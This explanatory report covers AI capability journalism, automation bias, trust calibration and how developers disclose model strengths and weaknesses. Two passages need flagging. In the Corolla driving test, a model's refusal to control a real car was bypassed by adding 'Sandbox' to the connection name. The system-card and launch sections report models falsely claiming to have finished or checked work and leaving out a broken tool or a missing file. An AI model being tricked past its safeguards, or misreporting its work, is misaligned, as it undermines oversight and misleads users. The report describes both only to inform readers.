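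The inference from coding to every desk job is much weaker. James Landay, a cofounder of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told CNN that code has a logical structure and that a machine can test whether it works, while many jobs aren't like that. Even if Shumer's account is accurate, it is evidence only about building apps.

Reporters can also find a success and a failure in the same test. In September three technology workers in San Francisco gave four general-purpose models control of a rented Toyota Corolla in a parking lot. Each model had up to three attempts, in one continuous chat, to drive a course marked with cones. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler) lists how far each attempt got.

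| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | not needed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The same result can be reported as one finish in 11 attempts, one in Astra's two attempts, or none in the four first attempts. The headlines differed even more. 新智元's *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！* announced that GPT-6 had just passed the off-road part of the Chinese driving test in a real car, though the course was not an official test. Позняковская's (2026) Ukrainian report, *ИИ не смог управлять даже Corolla*, said that AI couldn't even drive a Corolla and that eight of the 11 tests had ended in crashes.

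Gault (2026), in *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla*, called the results mixed and interviewed the team. The team wanted to find out whether a model could drive a car at all, and one completed run answers that. Ramabadran said the point was never that people should plug ChatGPT into their cars. The team also published its code, prompts and videos, so anyone can see what happened on the other ten attempts.

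Even the number of attempts depends on what counts as an attempt. According to 新智元, Astra at first refused to send commands to a real car, and the team got past this after adding "Sandbox", programmers' term for an isolated test environment, to the connection's name. The results table lists two attempts for Astra and no refusals.

### One proof, two readings

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is roughly a century of computing time for one agent, far more than a subscriber gets in a chat window. Live Science also reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing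 of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

A person who solved such a problem could presumably learn to do most office work, so people may read the result as proof of general ability. OpenAI's marketing makes this inference easy. Its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, titled "A new generation of intelligence", mentions the model's help with long-open mathematical problems alongside web browsing and professional work. OpenAI doesn't claim there that one implies the other, but readers may well infer it.

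The programmer Jay Kruer thinks investors have made that mistake. He argues in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that AI companies' valuations rest on the idea that models can soon replace most knowledge workers, and that the Navier-Stokes proof is poor evidence for this. Mathematicians had spent decades refining the exact statement of the problem, and a program called Lean could check every step of the answer. Most work has neither an exact specification nor a reliable checker. Writing a specification can take more work than doing the job, and people can't review everything that thousands of agents produce. Kruer expects full automation mainly where failures do little harm, where tasks are narrow, or where firms already pay for rigorous checks, as in chip design.

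This is a good argument against inferring office skills from a proof. The proof needed to be right only once, and a checker could discard every failed attempt, whereas an office assistant's failed attempts reach the people it works for. But Kruer also claims that models generalise well only to tasks very close to those in their training. Ramabadran told Gault that AI companies had very probably not trained their models to drive a real car, so the Corolla's slow lap of a parking lot suggests that models can generalise slightly further than Kruer describes, though one lap can't refute the claim.

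### Examples against statistics

Research on exemplars, the individual cases journalists use to illustrate a story, suggests that printing the failure rate next to an anecdote corrects for selection less than it should.

In a 1980 study by Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett, people watched an interview with a prison guard who came across as either humane or cruel. The researchers told some viewers that the guard was typical, told others that he was not, and told the rest nothing. The interview shifted viewers' opinions of prison guards in general, even among those who had been told that this guard was unusual. In 1994 Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann gave people versions of a magazine story about carjacking. Those whose version described victims who died overestimated how often carjackings are fatal, although the story included general information about how often each outcome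 occurs.

If AI stories work in the same way, readers who see "ChatGPT told me to walk to the car wash" next to "right 99% of the time on everyday questions" will mostly remember the car wash. But these experiments weren't about AI, and the comparison is imperfect. A reader with a chatbot can repeat a viral question in a minute, while hardly anyone can interview more prison guards. Repeating the question may weaken the story's effect, or it may just give the reader one more anecdote. Readers may also have firmer opinions about AI than the participants had about carjacking. An experiment could test this by showing people a viral failure, a measured failure rate or both, and then asking them to predict the model's next ten answers.

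### Messages about what AI is

Media messages can also change what people think AI is. In a November 2024 experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues assigned 470 US adults without AI expertise to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos presented language models as machines that predict text, as tools for getting things done, or as companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

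The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, to 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. It raised the average for emotional capacities to 2.15, compared with 1.62. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing conclusions beyond what it said. Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings.

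People who saw the tool video rated their trust in models' output at 4.77, compared with 4.31 for those who saw the companion video, so believing that a model has more of a mind did not mean trusting it more. A story that makes AI seem human may therefore lead people to believe it has more of a mind without making them think it is accurate.

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and added eight factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants accepted Theta's answers about three-quarters of the time, with all four groups between 74% and 77%. But the machine video made people more careful about contradictory answers, which they accepted 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants overall. Using Theta also weakened the effect. In the companion group,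 cognitive ratings were 5.83 among people who hadn't yet used it and 5.41 among those who had.

This study is fairly direct evidence that a short message can change people's general beliefs about AI, and that these beliefs don't necessarily change behaviour. It doesn't cover anecdotes, because none of the videos showed a particular model succeeding or failing at a particular task. Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of a single video right after people watched it, while most people see many conflicting messages over months.

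### Checking a capability story

Much AI news is based on company announcements. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed 760 articles from six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. This was four years before ChatGPT, so the proportions may be quite different now, but reporters who cover a launch event still start from demonstrations the developer chose.

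Reporters can do a lot about this. Eadicicco got Shumer to name the model, and Gault linked to the driving team's prompts and videos. MotorBiscuit's reporter put the car wash question to ChatGPT. That at least confirmed that the failure was real, but readers would have learned more from ten tries on a named version. The cases above suggest six questions to ask of any story about what AI can or can't do.

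| Question | A case where the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which model and version? | Claude Opus 4.6 was right about the car wash ten times out of ten for Wunderlich. Every other Claude model was wrong all ten times. |
| Which tier and settings? | With thinking switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave chorrocks the same wrong answer, word for word. |
| What was the exact prompt? | GPT-OSS-120B was right once in ten tries for Wunderlich, but preferred driving in all six wordings in *The Model Says Walk*. |
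| How many attempts were there? | Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time Wunderlich asked and wrong the next ten times. |
| What is the comparison? | Of 10,000 people who answered Wunderlich's question, 28.5% also said to walk. |
| When did it happen? | Eadicicco set Shumer's essay against METR's finding that AI slowed developers down, which came from tools a year older. |

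## How beliefs turn into too much or too little reliance

A wrong belief about a model causes harm only when someone acts on it, by accepting a bad answer, skipping a check or doing by hand what the model would have done better. Researchers studied such choices on ships, in cockpits and in factories decades before chatbots, and most of the vocabulary for describing them comes from that work.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

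In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways automation use goes wrong. Misuse is relying on a system too much. Disuse is neglecting a system that would help, often because it has raised too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without considering how the people who work with the system will perform. AI researchers now mostly call misuse "overreliance" and disuse "underreliance".

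*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of both too much and too little reliance. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or on its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. An AI reviewing a contract might wrongly advise a lawyer to delete a useful clause, and the lawyer deletes it. Or it might overlook a harmful clause, and the lawyer approves the contract because the AI raised no objection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both errors from aviation and monitoring work. The recent language model experiments described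 below test only wrong advice, so they can't show what users miss when a chatbot leaves something out.

The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with an AI's help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation. Reliance is what the person then does. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency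 about automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

In everyday speech, people mix the two. One respondent in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the information had to be correct. The stakes don't change how accurate an answer is, but they should change how sure someone needs to be before acting on it, so the respondent was describing a sensible adjustment of reliance.

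Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system on a task matches the system's reliability on that task. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. Someone with high functional specificity has a separate level of trust for each thing a system does, while someone with low specificity has one level for the whole system. Trust can also be specific in time, meaning that it changes as the system's capabilities change.

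### Right on average, wrong in practice

Low specificity can lead to worse results even when a person's average trust is correct. Suppose Carla has equal numbers of A and B tasks and gets 70% of each right on her own. Her model gets 95% of A tasks and 40% of B tasks right.

| When Carla uses the model | A tasks | B tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
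| Only for A | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Only for B | 70% | 40% | 55% |

If Carla believes the model gets 67.5% of everything right, she is correct on average. But that is less than her own 70%, so she never uses the model and ends up 12.5 points below the best result. If she underrated herself slightly, at 65%, she would use it for everything and end up 15 points below.

If Carla has a single level of trust in the model, she will use it for both kinds of task or for neither, which is the all-or-nothing adoption that Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts. Either way, she can't reach 82.5%. To do better, she needs separate beliefs about A and B, but they don't have to be precise. She will make the best choice as long as her estimate is above 70% for A and below 70% for B.

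### Measuring appropriate reliance

Counting how often people follow an AI can't show whether they were right to. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer a question alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. Two rates describe the result:

relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers that the person changed to the AI's right answer) / (all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right)

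relative self-reliance = (right first answers that the person kept) / (all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong)

Ideally, both rates are 100%. A low first rate indicates underreliance, and a low second rate indicates overreliance. The measures leave out cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

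If Carla's errors are independent of the model's, using it only for A gives her about 70% on the first measure and 92% on the second. If she could always tell when the model was right, she would score 100% on both and get about 90% of her tasks right. But it may be impossible to tell. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern people can learn, from random ones, which don't. If the model's errors on 5% of A tasks are random, Carla should follow it on every A task. Losing some right answers that way isn't bad judgment, so a score below 100% can be the best anyone could achieve.

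In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. They found that researchers still define the term in different ways, and they argue that measuring trust can't substitute for measuring appropriate reliance. Twenty of the studies used novices, and twenty had people answer before they saw the AI's advice. Chatbot users, by contrast, often ask first and never form their own answer.

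### The consultants and later field studies

The experiment that introduced the "jagged frontier" in 2023 was also an early test of how professionals rely on a language model. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues; published in a journal in 2026), 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

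Eighteen tasks about developing and launching a new product were within GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that graders rated their work about 32% higher in quality. The researchers chose a brand strategy case as a task beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes, and GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the clues.

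| Brand strategy case | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and introduction to prompting | 60% |

On average, the two groups with GPT-4 did 19 percentage points worse than the group without it. The group given an introduction to prompting did worst, perhaps because the introduction made them more confident in the tool. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants relied on GPT-4 too much, even though they were working in their own field. But the researchers used a single case, which they picked because GPT-4 would fail at it, so the result can't show how often AI misleads consultants in a normal week. Current models might well solve the case.

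Later field studies also found both gains and losses. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites research in which AI made customer service workers more productive, and another study in which it made customer service chats more efficient but substantially lowered customers' ratings. METR's trial with software developers found that AI slowed them down in early 2025, though that effect seems to have ended within a year. These studies measured the overall result, and a bad result could come from overreliance, time lost to checking, or a poor tool.

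*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more direct check from a trial in real clinics. Researchers tested whether a program could distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. The doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's assessments into their notes on a large scale. The test can't show whether they judged its output carefully or ignored it.

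### Doctors who get wrong advice

The clearest recent evidence of automation bias with a language model comes from a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group's recommendations were error-free, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the other group's six.

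Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice on three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors did not affect the other three, they lowered scores on the cases with flawed advice by about 28 points.

Part of that loss may come from missing good advice rather than from automation bias. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, describes the comparison group as unassisted, but those doctors had good advice from ChatGPT. A doctor in the other group who rejected every wrong recommendation would still have lacked that help. A third group with no AI would separate the harm of being misled from the effect of missing good advice.

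An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested 60 doctors trained to use AI, with and without access to a model. The KAUST abstract reports a gain of 27.5 points with access. The two trials can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that having no AI could lower a doctor's score more than having one that was wrong half the time.

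Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both sides of reliance in one experiment. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer with sources from CORA, a system built on the language model Llama 4 Scout, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts give this breakdown:

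| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance was 64.3% (110 of 171), and relative self-reliance was 64.6% (31 of 48). Although these rates were almost the same, doctors missed 61 right answers by rejecting good advice and lost 17 by accepting bad advice, because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the doctors would have done better by copying it every time.

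That doesn't mean doctors should copy CORA. The questions came from public benchmarks, which the model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions from newer case reports, which it could not have seen, the Llama 4 version got 62.2% right. These questions were also a different type, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but doctors who had learned to distrust benchmark scores would have some reason for caution.

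The doctors seem to have decided whether to follow CORA mainly by looking at its sources. When they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted 76.9% of its useful corrections but kept only 8 of their 23 right answers when CORA was wrong. When they saw no support, they adopted 34% of the useful corrections and kept 23 of their 25 right answers when CORA was wrong. They followed CORA more often when they saw support, whether or not it was right. But Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad sources at random, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more kindly.

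Experience seems to protect people only partly against relying on wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment from before the spread of language models, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experts may also have less to gain. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't improve specialists' results.

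Published rates of automation bias can differ widely because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed a right judgment to a wrong one 38 times, a reported rate of about 7%. By the same method, the rate in Chanda and colleagues' study would be only 2% (17 of 736). But CORA could mislead doctors only when they were right and it was wrong, and in those cases the rate was 35%. The pathology experts made only 29 changes for the better, so the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good.

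There is less evidence from law. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested chatbots on Indian contract law and counted wrong verdicts given with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. These figures measure how often a lawyer would meet a confident error, not how many lawyers would act on one.

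### When a better model gives worse results

Bansal and colleagues showed that a better model can lead to worse results if it is good at different things than the old one. Qi and Wang describe another way this can happen, which they call the scaling paradox. In their mathematical model, the AI improves steadily, but the worker overestimates it and checks too little.

The worker spends t₀ hours setting up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then reviews the result for t hours. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is its scale and α is how well scale translates into success on this kind of work. If the AI fails, the worker fixes the project with probability 1 − e^(−t), so an hour of review rescues 63% of failures. In C working hours,

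successful projects = C × (1 − e^(−αs − t)) / (t + t₀)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows s, for example from the model's version or price, but has to guess α. If setup takes one hour, the best plan is to stop reviewing once the AI succeeds at least half the time. A worker who overestimates α will stop reviewing while the AI still succeeds less often than that.

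The table shows what happens in 100 hours if the worker's estimate of α is three times too high.

| AI succeeds alone | Worker believes | Successful projects, accurate belief | Successful projects, overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 27% | 33 | 32 |
| 20% | 49% | 36 | 23 |
| 30% | 66% | 38 | 30 |
| 50% | 88% | 50 | 50 |

When the AI improves from 10% to 20%, the number of successful projects drops from 32 to 23, fewer than with no AI, because the worker has almost stopped reviewing and the AI isn't good enough to work alone. Qi and Wang prove that a drop like this occurs whenever the worker overestimates the AI by enough. If the worker's belief is accurate or too low, a better AI never reduces the number of successes.

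An overestimate of this size is plausible if the worker can't see all the errors. By the earlier formula for unnoticed errors, if an AI succeeds 20% of the time and someone notices 64% of its failures, they would think it succeeds 49% of the time. It is less plausible that the belief would last, because about three-quarters of this worker's projects would fail and customers or colleagues would presumably complain. Qi and Wang reply that AI performs differently on every kind of task and changes every few months, so people's beliefs improve slowly with experience. That is a good reason to expect some error, but perhaps not one this large on work that somebody checks.

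The model's least realistic assumption is that a failed project does no harm beyond the time wasted. Under this assumption, if setup took only six minutes, workers should hand in unreviewed output from an AI that was right 9% of the time, which no law firm could do. If each failure cost nine times what a success earned, a worker with a one-hour setup should keep reviewing until the AI succeeded 95% of the time. Overestimating the AI would then be dangerous across a much wider range of success rates.

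The model also assumes that the worker is equally good at fixing every failure. The errors that remain in a strong AI model's output may be harder to spot, which would make review less effective than the formula implies. But real workers can review selectively, spending an hour on a doubtful project and a minute on a routine one.

Nobody has yet tested the paradox directly. Qi and Wang cite METR's 2025 trial, but that trial didn't compare a weaker model with a stronger one. METR's November 2026 pilot made that comparison, and its results favoured the stronger model. A direct test could give workers a series of improving models and record how long they review each one's output.

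### The cost of relying too little

In Qi and Wang's model, whether overestimating or underestimating AI does more harm changes as the AI improves. Suppose the AI succeeds 90% of the time and failures carry no extra penalty. Overestimating it then does no harm, because the worker is already right not to review its work. But a worker who reviews every project as if the AI had contributed nothing completes 45 projects in 100 hours instead of 90. If the penalty for failure is very high, some of that caution is worthwhile. Caution can also suit an employer, who pays for each use of the AI and so prefers more careful work on fewer projects than the worker would choose.

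Medical trials suggest that doctors already perform worse than they could because they rely too little on AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), some of the 50 doctors had access to GPT-4. It didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Part of this result may reflect poor prompting rather than underreliance, since doctors who prompted the model poorly may have received worse advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which doctors did benefit from AI, but the combination didn't clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

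Surveys suggest that relying on AI too much and relying on it too little are both common at work, though they can't establish how common. According to a KPMG study cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 66% of employees rely on AI output without checking its accuracy. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 report by the software company WalkMe in which 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools in the previous month and done the work by hand. But skipping a check is reasonable if the answer is very likely right and little depends on it, and working by hand is reasonable on a B task. To count the mistakes, a survey would need to measure how good the AI was at each task.

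People also seem to use algorithms less when more is at stake. In a 2023 study by Filiz and colleagues that Qi and Wang describe, 70.8% of participants chose an algorithm for less serious decisions, but only 50.7% did for more serious ones. High stakes justify more checking, but they don't justify rejecting an algorithm that is more accurate, because errors in serious decisions do more harm.

Overreliance is easier to see than underreliance, which may be why it gets more attention. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) quotes a passage in Article 14 of the EU AI Act that warns against "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of high-risk systems. The passage doesn't mention the risk of ignoring good output. When a lawyer in the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca* filed invented citations from a chatbot, the court imposed a sanction and the case became famous. If a doctor overrules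 a correct AI diagnosis, the doctor and patient may never learn of the mistake.

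## Publishing a model's strengths and weaknesses

Carla would get the best results if she knew that her model was better than her at A tasks and worse at B tasks. She might learn this by trial and error, but the developer has already tested the model on many kinds of work and could tell her before she starts. Developers publish a lot of test results, but few are in a form that would help her decide which tasks to hand over.

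### Launch posts

A launch post announces a new model, usually with tables comparing its scores with those of older and rival models. In the post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI leads with the best results, such as 98% on research mathematics and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It puts the weaker results in tables near the end.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best other model listed |
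|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions), with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| GeneBench Pro (science) | 37.1% | 32.3% |

Someone who reads that far can see that Astra isn't the best model for everything, but will still have trouble deciding what to use it for. The highest score in the AutomationBench row is 41.4%, which sounds poor, and there is no human score to show whether an office worker would do better. There is also no row for someone who wants help with invoices.

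According to the notes under the tables, each score is the highest a model reached at any effort setting. OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment or through its developer interface, where the output can differ slightly from ChatGPT's. A ChatGPT user on a lower setting may therefore get worse results than the tables show.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has headings for coding, cybersecurity, science and safety, but none for limitations. However, the Remote Labor Index result it reports is unusually easy to interpret. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, so it fell short on nearly six in ten real freelance jobs. Anthropic also explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. If Fable declines a biology question, the reason may be a safeguard rather than a lack of ability.

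OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, has no heading for limitations either, but it does report a weakness among the results from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In two of these tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

Reviewers soon described other problems. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) quotes Theo Browne, an early tester who had asked for a new level for the game Outer Wilds. After two hours, the model stopped to ask which of two obscurely named video files one of its own internal reviewers was using, which Browne couldn't have known. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers also saw the model get stuck in unproductive loops, give confusing replies and treat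 tasks as finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that it could still improve the user experience.

These anecdotes describe what a failure looks like. Users need to know this to recognize one, and they can't learn it from a benchmark score.

### System cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a model card with each model. This short document would describe what the model is for, how the developers tested it and where it does badly. A system card covers the whole product, including its safeguards, and can be much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 40,000 words, which would take most people nearly three hours to read.

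Most of the card is about safety, such as whether Astra helps people do harm or breaks out of restrictions. A patient lay reader can still find some everyday weaknesses in it. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, Astra scores 95.5 out of 100 on one version and 36.6 on another, HealthBench Hard. Graders award points for the things a good answer should include, so 36.6 doesn't mean that 63% of the answers are wrong. The reader can tell that Astra does much worse on hard medical questions, but not which kinds of questions those are.

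OpenAI tested Astra for factual errors on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use. It chose difficult cases for many of the card's other tests too. This is sensible for measuring progress, because an easy test would show none. Readers can learn from these tests that Astra has improved, but, as with a feed full of failures, they can't learn how often it is wrong.

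The section on deception has the most useful warning for an ordinary user. OpenAI picked coding tasks to elicit dishonesty and counted false reports, such as a claim to have finished or checked something. At the highest effort setting, Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. When the search tool wasn't working, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave this out of its final message. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions its products include to prevent such behaviour. Astra did clearly better than Sol, but a reader could still learn to ask for the test output or the web link instead of accepting a model's claim that it has checked.

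Published figures can also change. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had set up the test wrongly. The card now gives 64.7 for HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, while the launch post gives 63.4%.

Little is known about who reads these documents. The students who tried Copilot didn't mention any guidance from Microsoft. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that model cards vary widely in how informative and usable they are.

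### "Can make mistakes"

Almost every user sees the small print in the chat window that tells them to check the model's answers. Lefkowitz (2026), in *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, quotes three current versions. Gemini's tells users to "double-check responses", Claude's is nearly the same, and ChatGPT's is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Lefkowitz asks how a user is supposed to know which information is important, and thinks companies include these lines mainly to shift responsibility onto users. Lefkowitz argues that a company that took checking seriously would build tools for it, such as a box to tick beside each claim.

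If a warning applies equally to every answer, Carla can't use it to decide which tasks to keep giving the model. She might keep using the model for everything after a mild warning, or stop using it altogether after a stern one. A warning that the model is "often wrong on B tasks" could help her separate A from B.

The companies ask users to check the model's answers, not to stop using it. Checking everything would catch more errors, but Carla would put as much effort into checking A tasks, where 19 answers in 20 are right, as B tasks, where most are wrong. She would probably soon stop checking at all.

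Some evidence suggests that general caution isn't enough. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output but still scored lower with flawed advice, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The video about how language models predict text made viewers only slightly more careful with Theta's contradictory answers. Neither study compared a general warning with a specific one. The wording of a warning probably matters too. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Kocielnik and colleagues in which people's willingness to accept an imperfect AI depended on how the researchers framed its expected errors.

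### Profiles for different readers

Morris and colleagues want developers to publish capability profiles. Their three options for choosing the tasks suit different readers.

| Profile by | Who it suits | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability, such as memory or reasoning | Researchers and others who track progress towards general AI | Hard to translate into real tasks; may miss skills that people don't have |
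| Practical skill, such as writing or coding | Users choosing a model, and companies deciding what to build with it | Either a huge list or a somewhat arbitrary selection; job skills differ between cultures and change over time |
| Deployed impact, meaning the work people actually give to AI | Policymakers | Lags behind events, and the economic value of each task shifts |

The second kind would help Carla most. The cognitive profile is short enough for a model card, but "strong reasoning, weak visual perception" leaves her to work out which of her own tasks the model would do well, and she may well do that by imagining a person with those abilities. The jaggedness index would help her even less, because it reduces the profile back to one number.

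Morris and colleagues propose comparing measured and perceived profiles. This could show a developer which weaknesses to explain first. If users expected 84% on both A and B tasks, a help page about B would probably help the most. The comparison works better if the developer tests the whole product, including its tools and interface.

Besides model cards, the paper suggests lesson plans for schools and workplaces, and tutorials in which new users see tasks that show a model's strengths and weaknesses. It acknowledges that profiles may confuse users, who might need both public education and good design to benefit from them. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test any profiles on users, so it can't show how serious this problem is.

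### Rating the task as well as the model

A list of tested tasks can't tell people how a model will do on a task that isn't on it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to solve this by rating tasks and models on the same scales. They point out that DeepSeek-R1's average of 79.8% on a mathematics competition hardly helps anyone predict how it will do on a particular question, even one known to be very easy or very hard.

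Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (the task doesn't need this at all) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A story in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it, may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

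To build a model's profile, the researchers run it on a collection of 16,108 rated questions and plot how its success changes as the demand on each scale rises. The model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets about half the questions right. In their simplified example, a model and a new task have these ratings on four scales:

| Scale | Model's ability | Task's demand | Is the ability sufficient? |
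|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Second | 2 | 4 | no |
| Third | 4 | 1 | yes |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | yes |

The model will probably fail because of the second row. Anyone who compared only the averages would have predicted success, since the model's average ability (2.25) is well above the task's average demand (1.25). When a task's demand equals the model's ability, the model has about a 50% chance of success, so a cautious user would want its ability to exceed the demand by some margin.

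The scale for amount of work covers difficulty that comes from a task's length. Ten simple additions need no more mathematical ability than one, but a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

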